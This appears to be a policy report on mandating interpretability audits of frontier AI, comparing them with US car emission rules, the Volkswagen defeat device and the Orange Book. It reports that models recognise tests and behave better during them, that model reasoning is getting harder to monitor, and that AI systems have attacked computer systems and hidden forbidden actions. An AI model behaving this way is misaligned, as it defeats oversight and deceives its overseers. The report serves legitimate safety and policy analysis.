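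Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce accurate evidence without helping the investigator. The investigator sometimes hardly used the tool, sometimes couldn't separate useful output from noise, and sometimes saw the evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. A regulator who tested only the tool would miss these failures, even though an inspection depends on how the tool and its user perform together.

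The most discouraging result comes from flaws that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected responses. An AI investigator then edited each prompt in 5 to 15 ways to see which change made the behaviour disappear. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that generates random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed two of the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

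Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments as a source of questions with known answers. They gave an AI predictor a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. They counted an edit as effective if it had moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it had moved the rate by no more than 15. Some predictors saw only the conversation, while others could also consult a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for both target models and for predictors from three companies. Claude Fable 5 tried overnight to find better prompts and settings for the tools, but this didn't change the result.

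Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason for the contrast with auditing games. A planted flaw tends to leave something in the activations that doesn't belong there. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active even though nothing in the conversation mentions it. An ordinary mistake has no such stray concept because its cause is already visible in the prompt, like the names "max" and "min", and the auditor needs to know which of the many visible things mattered. The tools rarely provided that information. They usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but among edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder explicitly linked the two only 0.6% of the time.

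Karvonen and colleagues tested only behaviour whose cause can be revealed by editing the prompt, which anyone with access to the model could do without interpretability tools. They acknowledge that the tools might do better on questions that no edit can settle, but regard failure on the easier questions as a bad sign for the harder ones. A dangerous goal that arose by accident might resemble a planted flaw, an ordinary mistake or neither, so success in an auditing game, or any other contest built on hidden flaws, is weak evidence that the tools would find such a goal.

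### When the answer key is wrong

Some interpretability research tries to explain what individual parts of a model do, and the only answers to check these explanations against are those of other researchers. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested whether an AI agent could reproduce experts' explanations for six tasks. In one task, a small model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, designed its own experiments and explained each component's role. Its explanations agreed with the experts' often enough to look competitive.

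On closer inspection, some of the experts' answers were doubtful. One study had labelled a component a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the word just before the current one. Across 150 new passages, the component attended most to the preceding word only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues also found signs that Claude had memorised the published answer to at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial clues. A version that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments scored about as well as the full agent.

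A system that repeats the literature would pass the test without having examined anything, which makes it a realistic example of the sham method from the economic models. Haklay and colleagues propose a check that doesn't depend on experts. If two components have the same description, swapping one for the other should make little difference to the model. They present this check as a first step, and it solves only some of the problems they found.

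Karvonen and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the natural language autoencoder's reported successes. They looked at four published cases in which its output had suggested the cause of some behaviour, including the unexpected answers in Russian. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The autoencoder's suggestions may have been correct, but a fair test has to compare a tool's suggestions with what a capable model can guess without it.

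### Two laboratories change direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind researchers announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped pursuing a complete account of how neural networks work. They were disappointed with progress toward this, including their own. They would now choose problems that bear directly on safety and measure progress with *proxy tasks*, which are tests that can be run today and stand in for a later goal.

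The experience of Nanda's team with sparse autoencoders explains much of the change. The team spent much of 2024 on the method. For the first months, they judged it by how accurately it reconstructed activations. Accuracy improved, but they couldn't tell how useful the improvement was, so they tried the method on practical tasks. They had predicted, for example, that a detector built from a few features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this turned out to be mostly false. Attempts to remove knowledge from a model gave similarly poor results. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that probes and steering vectors did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

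The team's favourite example of useful work came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests and found a 0% rate of harmful behaviour. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well because it recognised these. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for "this is a test", the rate rose to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind, the best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it. The researchers were able to repair the test with only a rough idea of what was going on inside the model.

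Anthropic announced its own change a year later, on 3 December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the company's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain models completely to safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. Complete explanation has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going well. Anthropic now uses these translations to monitor its models in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

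Interpretability research has also become more urgent. Developers watch for bad behaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers also need to work out why Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

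Anthropic's earlier goal was to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The new plan also aims to catch problems and keeps roughly the same timetable, since 6 to 18 months from December 2026 runs from mid-2027 to mid-2028. But a monitor that its makers won't rely on as a main defence is well short of reliable detection, with about a year left. Even with better tools, Anthropic would need to know how many problems there are to know that a method detects most of them.

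### Is interpretability the wrong field to favour?

In a 2025 AI Frontiers commentary, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott called the search for mechanisms misguided. They argue that large neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or a society, whose behaviour comes from many parts acting together, so an explanation short enough for a person to follow would leave out most of what matters. They would rather start from large-scale patterns in a model's activations and work downwards. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Hendrycks added that the disappointing outcome was "entirely foreseeable" and that one approach had dominated the field for years. For a government, the objection is about priorities, because money and talent spent on interpretability are not available for other safety research.

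The objection is much stronger against reverse engineering than against interpretability as a whole. Probes and steering vectors also examine a model's internal computations, and they work with the kind of large-scale patterns that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. Google DeepMind similarly replies that near-complete reverse engineering is far out of reach, without ruling it out, and points to cases where partial understanding was useful. Lindsey's reasons for urgency also help answer the objection, because the alternatives to looking inside a model get worse if written reasoning becomes less informative. Fairly few people work on reverse engineering anyway. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time staff.

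Other researchers think the pessimism about mechanisms is premature. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence that single neurons respond to unrelated things. He re-examined InceptionV1, an early image model, and blames much of the confusion on its design and on weak tools. He finds that after ordinary design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. He calls this a working hypothesis, and his company has a commercial interest in it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response by testingthewaters (2026), praises Goodfire's work but points out that nobody outside the big developers knows whether it applies to models with unpublished designs. Legible neurons would also have to lead to better predictions,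 and tests so far have mostly not found such improvements.

One commenter on the Alignment Forum criticized Google DeepMind's insistence on measurable tasks, arguing that the most important discoveries come from curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how theirs would be used. Another replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental. If the first commenter is right, part of the field is suited to grants but not to prizes.

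Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that the field lacks criteria for success. In most of machine learning, a new method has to beat the old ones on an established test, but interpretability has no agreed test. They propose judging a finding by the decisions it makes possible, such as repairing a model, and by whether it beats simple alternatives like rewording the prompt. Researchers don't yet work this way. At a 2025 workshop on making interpretability actionable, 21.8% of the submitted papers were marked as not actionable enough by at least one reviewer.

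### Which goals have a checkable target

The field's goals differ a great deal in whether an outsider could verify success today.

| Goal | Can an outsider check success now? | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw that somebody planted | Yes, because the people who planted it know the answer | Whether the method finds accidental flaws |
| Predict the effect of editing a prompt | Yes, by making the edit | Whether the method works where no edit can settle the question |
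| Detect a chosen concept in activations | Yes, with labelled examples | How the detector performs on unfamiliar inputs |
| Run a known method more cheaply | Yes, by comparing cost and accuracy | Whether the original method was accurate enough |
| Explain a real incident | Partly, by editing prompts and searching training data | Whether other causes contributed |
| Detect that a model has recognised a test without mentioning it | Partly, by varying how realistic the test is | How often it really happens |
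| Detect most of a model's problems | No | How many problems there are |
| Show that a model has no hidden goal | No | Whether a failed search means there was nothing to find |
| Explain completely how a model works | No | What would count as complete |

Anthropic reports that its natural language autoencoder found signs that a model had recognised a test without saying so on 26% of problems in a popular coding test, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can observe directly whether the model had recognised the test, so these readings can only be partly checked. If they mean anything, they should fall when researchers make a test more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they either fell or stayed level in eleven tests. The readings can therefore show that the model recognises one test more easily than another, but not that the true rate is 26%.

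A prize or a legal standard could use any of the first four goals now, but a government might then treat the score as evidence about the last three. A high score on planted flaws would become a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement accepted in place of the outcome that matters, and the results of Karvonen and colleagues give a specific reason to doubt that the two are correlated.

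## Regulatory history: vehicle emission limits that demanded results, not devices

A government that can't name a working interpretability method could still require a result by a deadline and leave the method to developers. The best-known precedent is US regulation of car exhaust. In 1970 Congress ordered car makers to cut three pollutants by 90% within about five years, although no car on sale could meet the limits. For most of the previous decade, California had been more cautious, waiting for working equipment before requiring it.

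### California's two-device rule

Around 1960, cars in Los Angeles County released about 1,450 tons of hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) and 8,900 tons of carbon monoxide a day, according to the California Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board's *Report to Governor Edmund G. Brown and the Legislature* (1961). State health officials had already set a standard for exhaust of at most 275 parts per million of hydrocarbons and 1.5% carbon monoxide. Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act*, a history of early emission rules, reports that meeting this standard meant cutting an average uncontrolled car's hydrocarbons by 80% and its carbon monoxide by 60%.

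A 1960 law created the board to test devices that might meet these limits. New cars didn't need a device until one year after the board had certified two. *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations* (Miller and Solomon, 2009) explains that California waited for two because it didn't want to give the first inventor a monopoly. The board also had to consider what each device cost, how long it lasted and how easily an inspector could tell whether it was working.

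The law gave car makers a reason to hide their progress, because they did not have to clean up exhaust until somebody proved it could be done. Chrysler's engineers concluded in March 1962 that they could meet the limits by adjusting the fuel mixture and spark timing. But the industry's trade association had an unwritten policy that members would adopt and announce such improvements together, and other members criticised Chrysler for moving ahead. In March 1964 the association said its members would aim to comply with their 1967 models, and an internal memo that month described the objective as "holding the line".

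Four partnerships of parts makers and chemical companies applied for certification in 1961, and the California Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board approved all four of their systems in June 1964, in decisions listed in its *Resolutions Index*. Commercial Motor's *Exhaust-purifiers to be Compulsory in California* reported that three were catalytic converters, which clean exhaust through a chemical reaction, and the fourth burned the fumes at a very high temperature. The approvals made exhaust controls compulsory for 1966 models, a year earlier than the car makers had said they could manage. Two months later, the car makers announced that they would have their own systems ready in time.

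The car makers never used any of the four approved devices, on which the independent companies had spent some $20 million, according to Time's *Autos*. The independents had shown that cleaner exhaust was possible, but the car makers took the market. Miller and Solomon report that many of the independents then left the field because they found California's process too unreliable to justify the investment. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the trade association and the four largest car makers, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to eliminate competition in pollution controls. The companies settled that October, so no court decided whether the charge was true.

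A similar law for interpretability might try to avoid requiring immature techniques by making inspection compulsory only one year after an agency certified two methods that work. But a developer with a good method would have a reason to keep it secret, and developers might prefer to build their own methods rather than buy one that an independent company had got certified. Independent companies would also start from a weaker position than the parts makers, who could buy an ordinary car and bolt a device to it. Nobody can buy a copy of a leading closed AI model and take it apart.

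### Congress sets the result first

Federal policy had also waited for technology to be developed. In 1967 John Gardner, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, told Congress that pollution control "has tended to meander along" until regulation spurred it. The 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act set requirements without waiting for the technology to meet them. Their chief sponsor in the Senate, Edmund Muskie, said that protecting health might mean asking industries to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

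The law required car makers to cut emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90% by 1975, to 0.41 and 3.4 grams per mile. It required the same percentage cut in nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, by 1976, to 0.4 grams per mile. Car makers could use any technology that met these limits. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld the same approach for factories and power stations, ruling that states could set limits that existing technology could not meet (Ann Johnson, *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, Equitable Growth, 2016).

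The demand was a smaller leap than Muskie's language suggests. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) defines technology-forcing as requiring technology that may be undeveloped for wide commercial use but has been shown to be feasible in an experiment or a pilot. Catalytic converters fit this definition, since California had certified three of them six years before Congress acted. Engineers already knew the basic chemistry, although the certified converters had met much looser limits, and making them cheap, durable and effective enough for millions of cars was a serious engineering problem.

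Car makers could also ask the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to postpone the 1975 limits by one year. The law allowed this if companies had tried in good faith and the technology wasn't available. William Ruckelshaus, who then ran the agency, refused. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court told him to reconsider. The judges thought that wrongly refusing a delay, which could shut down much of a major industry, would be worse than wrongly granting one, which would mean another year of dirtier cars. They found that the EPA hadn't shown its technical forecasts to be reliable enough to take that risk. Ruckelshaus then granted the delay and set interim limits for 1975.

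Even the interim limits changed the cars. The National Research Council gives the share of new cars and light trucks with each type of equipment:

| Model year | No catalyst | Two-way catalyst | Three-way catalyst and/or fuel injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1975 | 16.7% | 80.7% | 2.4% |
| 1980 | 0% | 94.4% | 4.6% |
| 1981 | 0% | 31.0% | 69.0% |

A two-way catalyst converts hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into less harmful gases. Lead ruins the catalyst, and petrol at the time contained lead, so the government also had to get unleaded fuel into filling stations, which car makers couldn't have arranged alone. Outside interpretability researchers similarly depend on someone else to arrange access to frontier models.

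Nitrogen oxides were harder to reduce. Hotter combustion burns fuel more completely but produces more nitrogen oxides, so engineers risked increasing one pollutant as they reduced another. The three-way catalyst removes hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, but only if the engine keeps the ratio of air to fuel within a narrow range, which required an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a computer to adjust the fuel. In 1977 Congress postponed the full hydrocarbon cut to 1980 and the carbon monoxide cut to 1981. It also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit due in 1981 from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile, which turned a 90% cut into one of about 75%. The federal nitrogen oxide limit didn't return to roughly its original level until the 1990s.

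The law therefore achieved two of its three targets five or six years late and missed the third for about two decades. This is still a large result, and later rules went further. According to Johnson, the nitrogen oxide limit fell by about 98% between 1975 and the mid-2000s. She adds that the computers engineers installed to control exhaust had the unplanned benefit of making cars more reliable.

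### Did the law cause the inventions?

Companies might have developed cleaner cars without the law. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) examines 2,098 US patents on emission controls from 1970 to 1998 for signs of the law's influence. Patenting rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade, and stayed below 50 patents a year until the late 1980s, a period in which Congress added no stricter limits. Patenting rose again as California and then Congress tightened the rules around 1990. The paper concludes that the standards induced innovation.

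The timing supports them, and they took account of general trends in car patents. But their data begin in the year of the law, so the data can't show how fast patenting was growing before it. They also acknowledge that patents vary enormously in value. A patent count can show that companies worked harder on a problem, but not that it was the right problem.

*Forcing technological change* (Lee, Veloso and colleagues, 2010) added interviews and technical papers to the patent evidence. It found that parts suppliers were important sources of innovation in the 1970s and that car makers gradually took the lead. Two of the companies with the most patents, W.R. Grace and Universal Oil Products, had been partners in the devices that car makers ignored in 1964. A limit that applied to every car gave them a better market than California's trigger had, because car makers now had to buy or build something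 that worked.

The most useful comparison is with airbags. In 1970 the federal highway safety agency ordered car makers to install automatic crash protection, starting with the front seats by July 1973. Car makers faced this demand for new technology at about the same time as the emission limits, and opposed both. They fitted catalysts to most cars within five years, while the airbag rule went through repeated delays and changes. In 2002 David Gerard and Lester Lave, who later wrote *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005) about the emission limits, attributed the difference to the regulators' credibility. The safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, which gave car makers a reason to keep lobbying it, while the EPA needed an act of Congress for most delays.

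Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, call the airbag and catalyst cases close to an ideal natural experiment but doubt Gerard and Lave's explanation. They think Gerard and Lave ignore the details of the technology and assume that car makers could have delivered both systems on time. Airbags and catalysts posed different engineering problems and required different kinds of cooperation with suppliers, so the airbag might have arrived late under a tougher regulator too. Because the two cases differ in both the regulator and the technology, nobody can separate the effects of the two.

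The same difficulty affects the whole history, because nobody can observe the 1970s without the Clean Air Act. California's own limits might have brought catalysts to market a few years later. People also tend to study famous successes, so these cases can't show how often the technology needed to meet a limit fails to appear. They don't prove that fixed limits were the cheapest policy, either. *Looking Back at Fifty Years of the Clean Air Act*, a review of the evidence on air-quality rules, finds that programmes in which companies trade pollution permits cut emissions further and at lower cost than conventional mandates. Trading is an even less promising model for AI, because companies would need a unit of risk to trade.

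### A quota with only one way to comply

In 1990 California set its most ambitious target, requiring large car makers to sell a rising share of vehicles with no tailpipe emissions, reaching 10% of sales by the early 2000s. The rule was written as an outcome standard, but battery-powered cars were the only realistic way to comply, so the state had come close to requiring a particular technology. Batteries didn't improve fast enough, and California revised the rule several times and scaled it back.

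Miller and Solomon don't consider the quota a failure. They credit it with rapid progress in electric vehicles and with helping to bring hybrid cars to market, since hybrids use some of the same components. Both worked for an association of state air-quality agencies, which had an interest in such rules being well regarded, and they wrote in 2009, before electric cars sold in large numbers. Their argument is plausible, but they judge the quota by the technology it helped produce instead of by whether it met its target. A rule that misses its target and produces something useful may be good research policy, but it doesn't give the public the protection they were promised.

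California could accept a late result because ordinary cars were an adequate substitute in the meantime. If an AI regulator's deadline arrived before the technology was ready, the regulator would have to waive the requirement or keep new models off the market. If developers expected a waiver, they would have less reason to do the research.

Companies' forecasts are a poor guide to when a target is achievable. American car makers attacked another of California's 1990 limits, for ultra-low-emission petrol cars, as unrealistically expensive. In January 1995 Honda announced an engine that could meet it at a reasonable cost, and a Ford spokesperson soon said that probably all manufacturers had some vehicles at that level. But car makers had also said that they couldn't meet the original nitrogen oxide limit or the electric car quota on time, and they were right. A regulator needs its own engineers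 to judge which of these claims are true. Few people outside the frontier AI developers have worked on the largest models, so a government setting interpretability targets would depend heavily on companies with a stake in the answer.

### Cars that behaved well only when tested

Before a manufacturer can sell a car in the United States, it has to show that a prototype will meet emission limits for its whole useful life. Regulators and manufacturers later test cars that customers have been driving, and the EPA can order a recall if a model fails. These later tests are good at catching equipment that wears out but can miss equipment programmed to recognise a test.

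In 1998 seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled US government charges that their software controlled nitrogen oxides during the official test but let them rise on the highway. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars overrode the pollution controls except under the precise conditions of a test. According to Johnson, the company did this to give customers the performance and fuel economy it thought they wanted. Repeating the laboratory tests wouldn't have revealed the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess pollution by attaching portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

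AI models can also learn to recognise tests and behave better during them, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4.5, without anybody intending it. Volkswagen's engineers knew what they had written, and investigators could read the software. Nobody writes the corresponding part of an AI model, so the developer may be as unaware of it as the regulator.

On-road testing is also harder to copy for AI. A portable instrument measures the same gas on the road as in the laboratory, so the two readings can be compared directly. Developers can monitor how people use their models, but they don't know which of millions of ordinary conversations would reveal a dangerous tendency, and some tendencies may appear only in situations that haven't happened yet. Reading a model's activations could help by showing whether it has recognised a test. This would make behavioural tests more trustworthy, which is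 a more modest task for interpretability than replacing them.

### What carries over to AI

Four conditions helped emission limits to force new technology, and AI only partly meets them.

| Condition | Car exhaust | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable target | Instruments measure each pollutant | Testers can count harmful responses, but can't measure hidden goals |
| An agreed test | Every car follows an official driving pattern | Developers and evaluators mostly choose their own tests |
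| A credible penalty | A car that fails can't go on sale, and regulators can order recalls | The White House accord is voluntary, and the main federal bill hasn't passed |
| Outside suppliers | Parts makers could buy a car and sell equipment for it | Outside researchers need permission to examine leading closed models |

Governments could fix the last two by passing laws. Congress can create penalties and could require developers to give qualified outsiders access, but it can't create a measurement by passing a law.

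A legislature could set a standard for something that people can already measure, such as the share of planted flaws that a developer finds. Requiring developers to find nine out of ten by 2030, without using the training data, would be technology-forcing, because auditors with the best new tool still missed the planted flaw in most attempts. Developers would probably invest heavily in meeting the standard. But planted flaws are only a proxy for the flaws that matter, whereas vehicle emission tests measure the same nitrogen oxides that form smog.

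Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this objection in *Beyond Benchmarks*, arguing that safety tests work when a causal theory connects the test to later performance. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h, physics gives engineers good reason to expect that it will also protect them at 30 km/h. AI researchers have no comparable theory. A chatbot that refuses every dangerous request in a test may have learned to react to a word they all contain, and it may accept the same requests when they are reworded.

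Their conclusion is probably too strong. Regulators approve some drugs without fully understanding how they work, and a large random sample of conversations does give some evidence about similar conversations. Stanovsky and colleagues accept that regulation doesn't need a perfect theory. But sampling is least informative about rare, catastrophic behaviour, which frontier AI rules are meant to prevent. Interpretability researchers are also still trying to develop the missing theory, so a regulator can't write a standard meant to bring about their success by assuming they have already succeeded.

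### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, is meant to require a result without specifying how to measure it. Its strictest duties would apply to developers that, over three years, have more than $5 billion in revenue and spend at least $10 billion on AI development. Each developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

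This definition leaves a lot to judgement. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $20 billion and the catastrophe it might cause would cost $1 trillion. The model is acceptable if the chance of catastrophe is below 2%. One verifier estimates 1% and approves the model, while another estimates 4% from the same evidence and rejects it. Two laboratories that disagreed this much about a car's exhaust could check their instruments, but the verifiers have nothing comparable to check. The definition would also allow more useful models to be more dangerous, whereas the limits for passenger cars did not allow more useful cars to pollute more.

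The bill deals with this uncertainty by regulating the verifiers. An applicant for a licence would submit its own tests and metrics, and a plan for keeping them up to date. The Commerce Department could revoke the licence if those methods became obsolete, or if models the verifier had approved failed to meet the standard. Verifiers could therefore lose their business by being too lenient. But the first clear evidence of a bad judgement might be a catastrophe, and a lenient verifier could earn fees for years before one occurred, which weakens the threat.

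These provisions could help interpretability more than a mandate would. A verifier could include an experimental method in its plan, use it alongside behavioural tests and drop it if it didn't work. If a method were shown to work, the rule against obsolete methods could push other verifiers to adopt it. But this approach is closer to California's 1960 law than to the Clean Air Act, because somebody has to prove the method works before anyone has to use it. Developers would again have a reason not to publicise a technique that might expose their models to tougher inspection. The bill would give verifiers access to a developer's unredacted records and assessments, though, so developers would find it harder to hide a method than Chrysler's rivals might have.

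A developer that broke the bill's verification rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. The bill would bar states from adding their own requirements for frontier safety reporting and audits. In car regulation, California usually set limits first and the federal government followed, so this provision would remove one way to try out stricter rules.

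Representatives introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to committee the same day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September.

### Anthropic's draft and the White House accord

In October 2026, Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill, which the company had circulated to lawmakers. Like the FRONTIER Act, it requires outside evaluators. But the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define a safe model, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Hashim criticizes the draft but praises its provisions on company security and on automated AI research. He quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects evaluators to compete by offering developers the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. That would leave little demand for interpretability,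 which is expensive and might reveal problems with a developer's model.

Under the draft, Congress would have to pass a new law whenever the country needed a stricter standard. Congress could set the 1970 emission limits itself because it had numbers to write down. A law passed before anybody knows the right numbers needs some way to add them later.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. In June, Amodei had called for a broader power to block models that failed third-party tests. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court, which would consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Critics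 point out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

The judges in *International Harvester* at least compared both mistakes, and favoured delay because a year of dirtier cars seemed less harmful than closing factories. Wrongly approving a model that might help someone build a biological weapon could be far worse than wrongly refusing it, so a court that considered only the harm from blocking it would overlook what could be the greater harm. Anthropic has said that it will revise the draft's wording on state laws and has suggested that later proposals will address other criticisms. The draft is still a company's proposal and has no legal force.

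The White House accord is already in operation, but it is voluntary, and in early December its deadlines for hiring auditors and setting control standards had not yet arrived. California set exhaust limits in 1959 and then began testing devices against them. The first AI auditors, by contrast, will start work without a common limit, and probably without a common test, so their early reports may be hard to compare. They could still help by recording which methods they tried on each model, including interpretability tools, and what each method missed. Regulators would need this information to set a limit that is demanding but achievable.

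## Regulatory history: rules that relied on a method before it was proven

The 1970 Clean Air Act required a result and let car makers choose the method. Other authorities have required a method, or trusted a measurement, before anyone had shown that it worked. In the 1980s, the US Department of Defense asked computer makers for proofs of security that very few people could write. Around the same time, doctors prescribed heart drugs because the drugs improved a reading on a monitor. More recently, lawmakers have told lenders and other companies to explain decisions made by software, although different methods often give conflicting explanations. How well these policies worked depended largely on whether anyone checked the method against the result people cared about.

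### The Orange Book

In the 1960s, computers began serving many users at once through separate terminals. This was a problem for the armed forces because someone without a security clearance might share a machine with classified files. In 1970, an expert panel under Willis Ware told the Pentagon that existing technology couldn't safely keep such users out of those files.

The military first paid contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s it decided instead to publish criteria, let commercial computer makers build products to meet them, and grade the results. The criteria, published in 1983 and revised in 1985, became known as the Orange Book after the colour of the cover. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) is a first-hand account by someone who reviewed the criteria before publication and later managed a commercial project that aimed for the top class.

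| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None (for systems that failed the higher classes) | – |
| C1 | Users can keep others out of their files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, a record of security events, and no access to other users' leftover data | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels on files, with access rules that users can't override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
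| B3 | A convincing argument that the design fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | Formal verification that the design fits the model | 4 |

The counts add up Lipner's yearly figures, and some are for new versions of a product that had already passed.

The access rules that begin at B1 are simple to write down. The Department of Defense (1985) text gives every program and file a security level. If L stands for that level, and we leave aside special categories of secret, a program may

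read a file only if L(program) ≥ L(file)

write to a file only if L(program) ≤ L(file)

The first rule stops a program with secret clearance from reading top-secret files. The second stops a program that can read top-secret files from copying their contents into an unclassified file. Both come from a mathematical model that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed in the early 1970s at MITRE, a research organisation that advised the Air Force.

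### Proving the design but not the program

To earn an A1 rating, a computer maker had to write a formal model of its security policy and prove that the model was consistent. It then had to write a formal specification of the system's design and show that it agreed with the model, using software tools where they existed. The maker needed only an informal argument that the program itself matched the specification. Earlier drafts had included a higher class, A2, which required a proof of the program. The published text replaced A2 with a sketch of future work, most of it described as "beyond current technology".

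*Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports that on one early project, trained specialists verified perhaps two to six lines of program a day, and that probably fewer than 200 people could do such work. The security core that Digital Equipment later built for its VAX computers had almost 50,000 statements. At four a day, one specialist would have needed about 12,500 working days, or 50 years, to verify it.

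Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built proof software, thought the compromise was misleading. They objected most to projects in which one team wrote the program while a separate team wrote the specification and checked that instead of the program. They called this a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, replied that a proof about the program is irrelevant if the specification is wrong, and that checking the design was the quickest way to find serious flaws. He added that by the time anybody had proved a whole system correct, its maker would be selling a version three or four releases newer.

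Experience supported both sides. On an early project at the System Development Corporation, the programmers finished first, and the mathematicians then derived the formal specification from the finished code. A specification written that way describes whatever the programmers built, including any mistakes. On a later project, Blacker, the company's mathematicians reviewed the designs and code during development and found problems early. But Blacker took from 1984 to 1991 to reach A1, including five years of evaluation.

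The definition of security was also open to doubt. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary "System Z", which responds to any request by downgrading every user and file to the lowest security level. Anyone could then read anything, yet McLean argued that a central theorem of the Bell–LaPadula model still held. Whether this refutes the model is disputed. Interpretability has a similar weakness, because a description of an AI model's activations can score well without being true.

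Requiring an immature method does not necessarily speed up its development. Military money helped to build the early verification tools, and the System Development Corporation's staff became much better at using them. But the government's evaluation centre endorsed only three sets of tools, and their developers then had to convert them to run on Multics, the centre's shared computer system, when everyone else was moving to stand-alone machines. Endorsement also brought export controls. Stephen Walker, who had led the Pentagon's computer security work, said that officials had "basically submerged" the technology without advancing it. An official list of approved interpretability tools could have the same effect.

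### "C2 by '92"

The centre's staff expected computer makers to start at C2 and move to higher ratings as demand grew. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher. One of them, Honeywell's SCOMP, was the first product to earn an A1 rating but sold fewer than 30 copies. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would add at most 5% to the market available at B3, so the company gave up the formal work.

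Digital's system for the VAX reached full outside testing in late 1989, eight years after the company conceived it. By then the VAX hardware was slow and expensive compared with newer machines, and many customers had switched from shared computers to workstations. Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the system. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which proof and evaluation made secure products late and expensive, so few people bought them, which further raised the cost of each copy.

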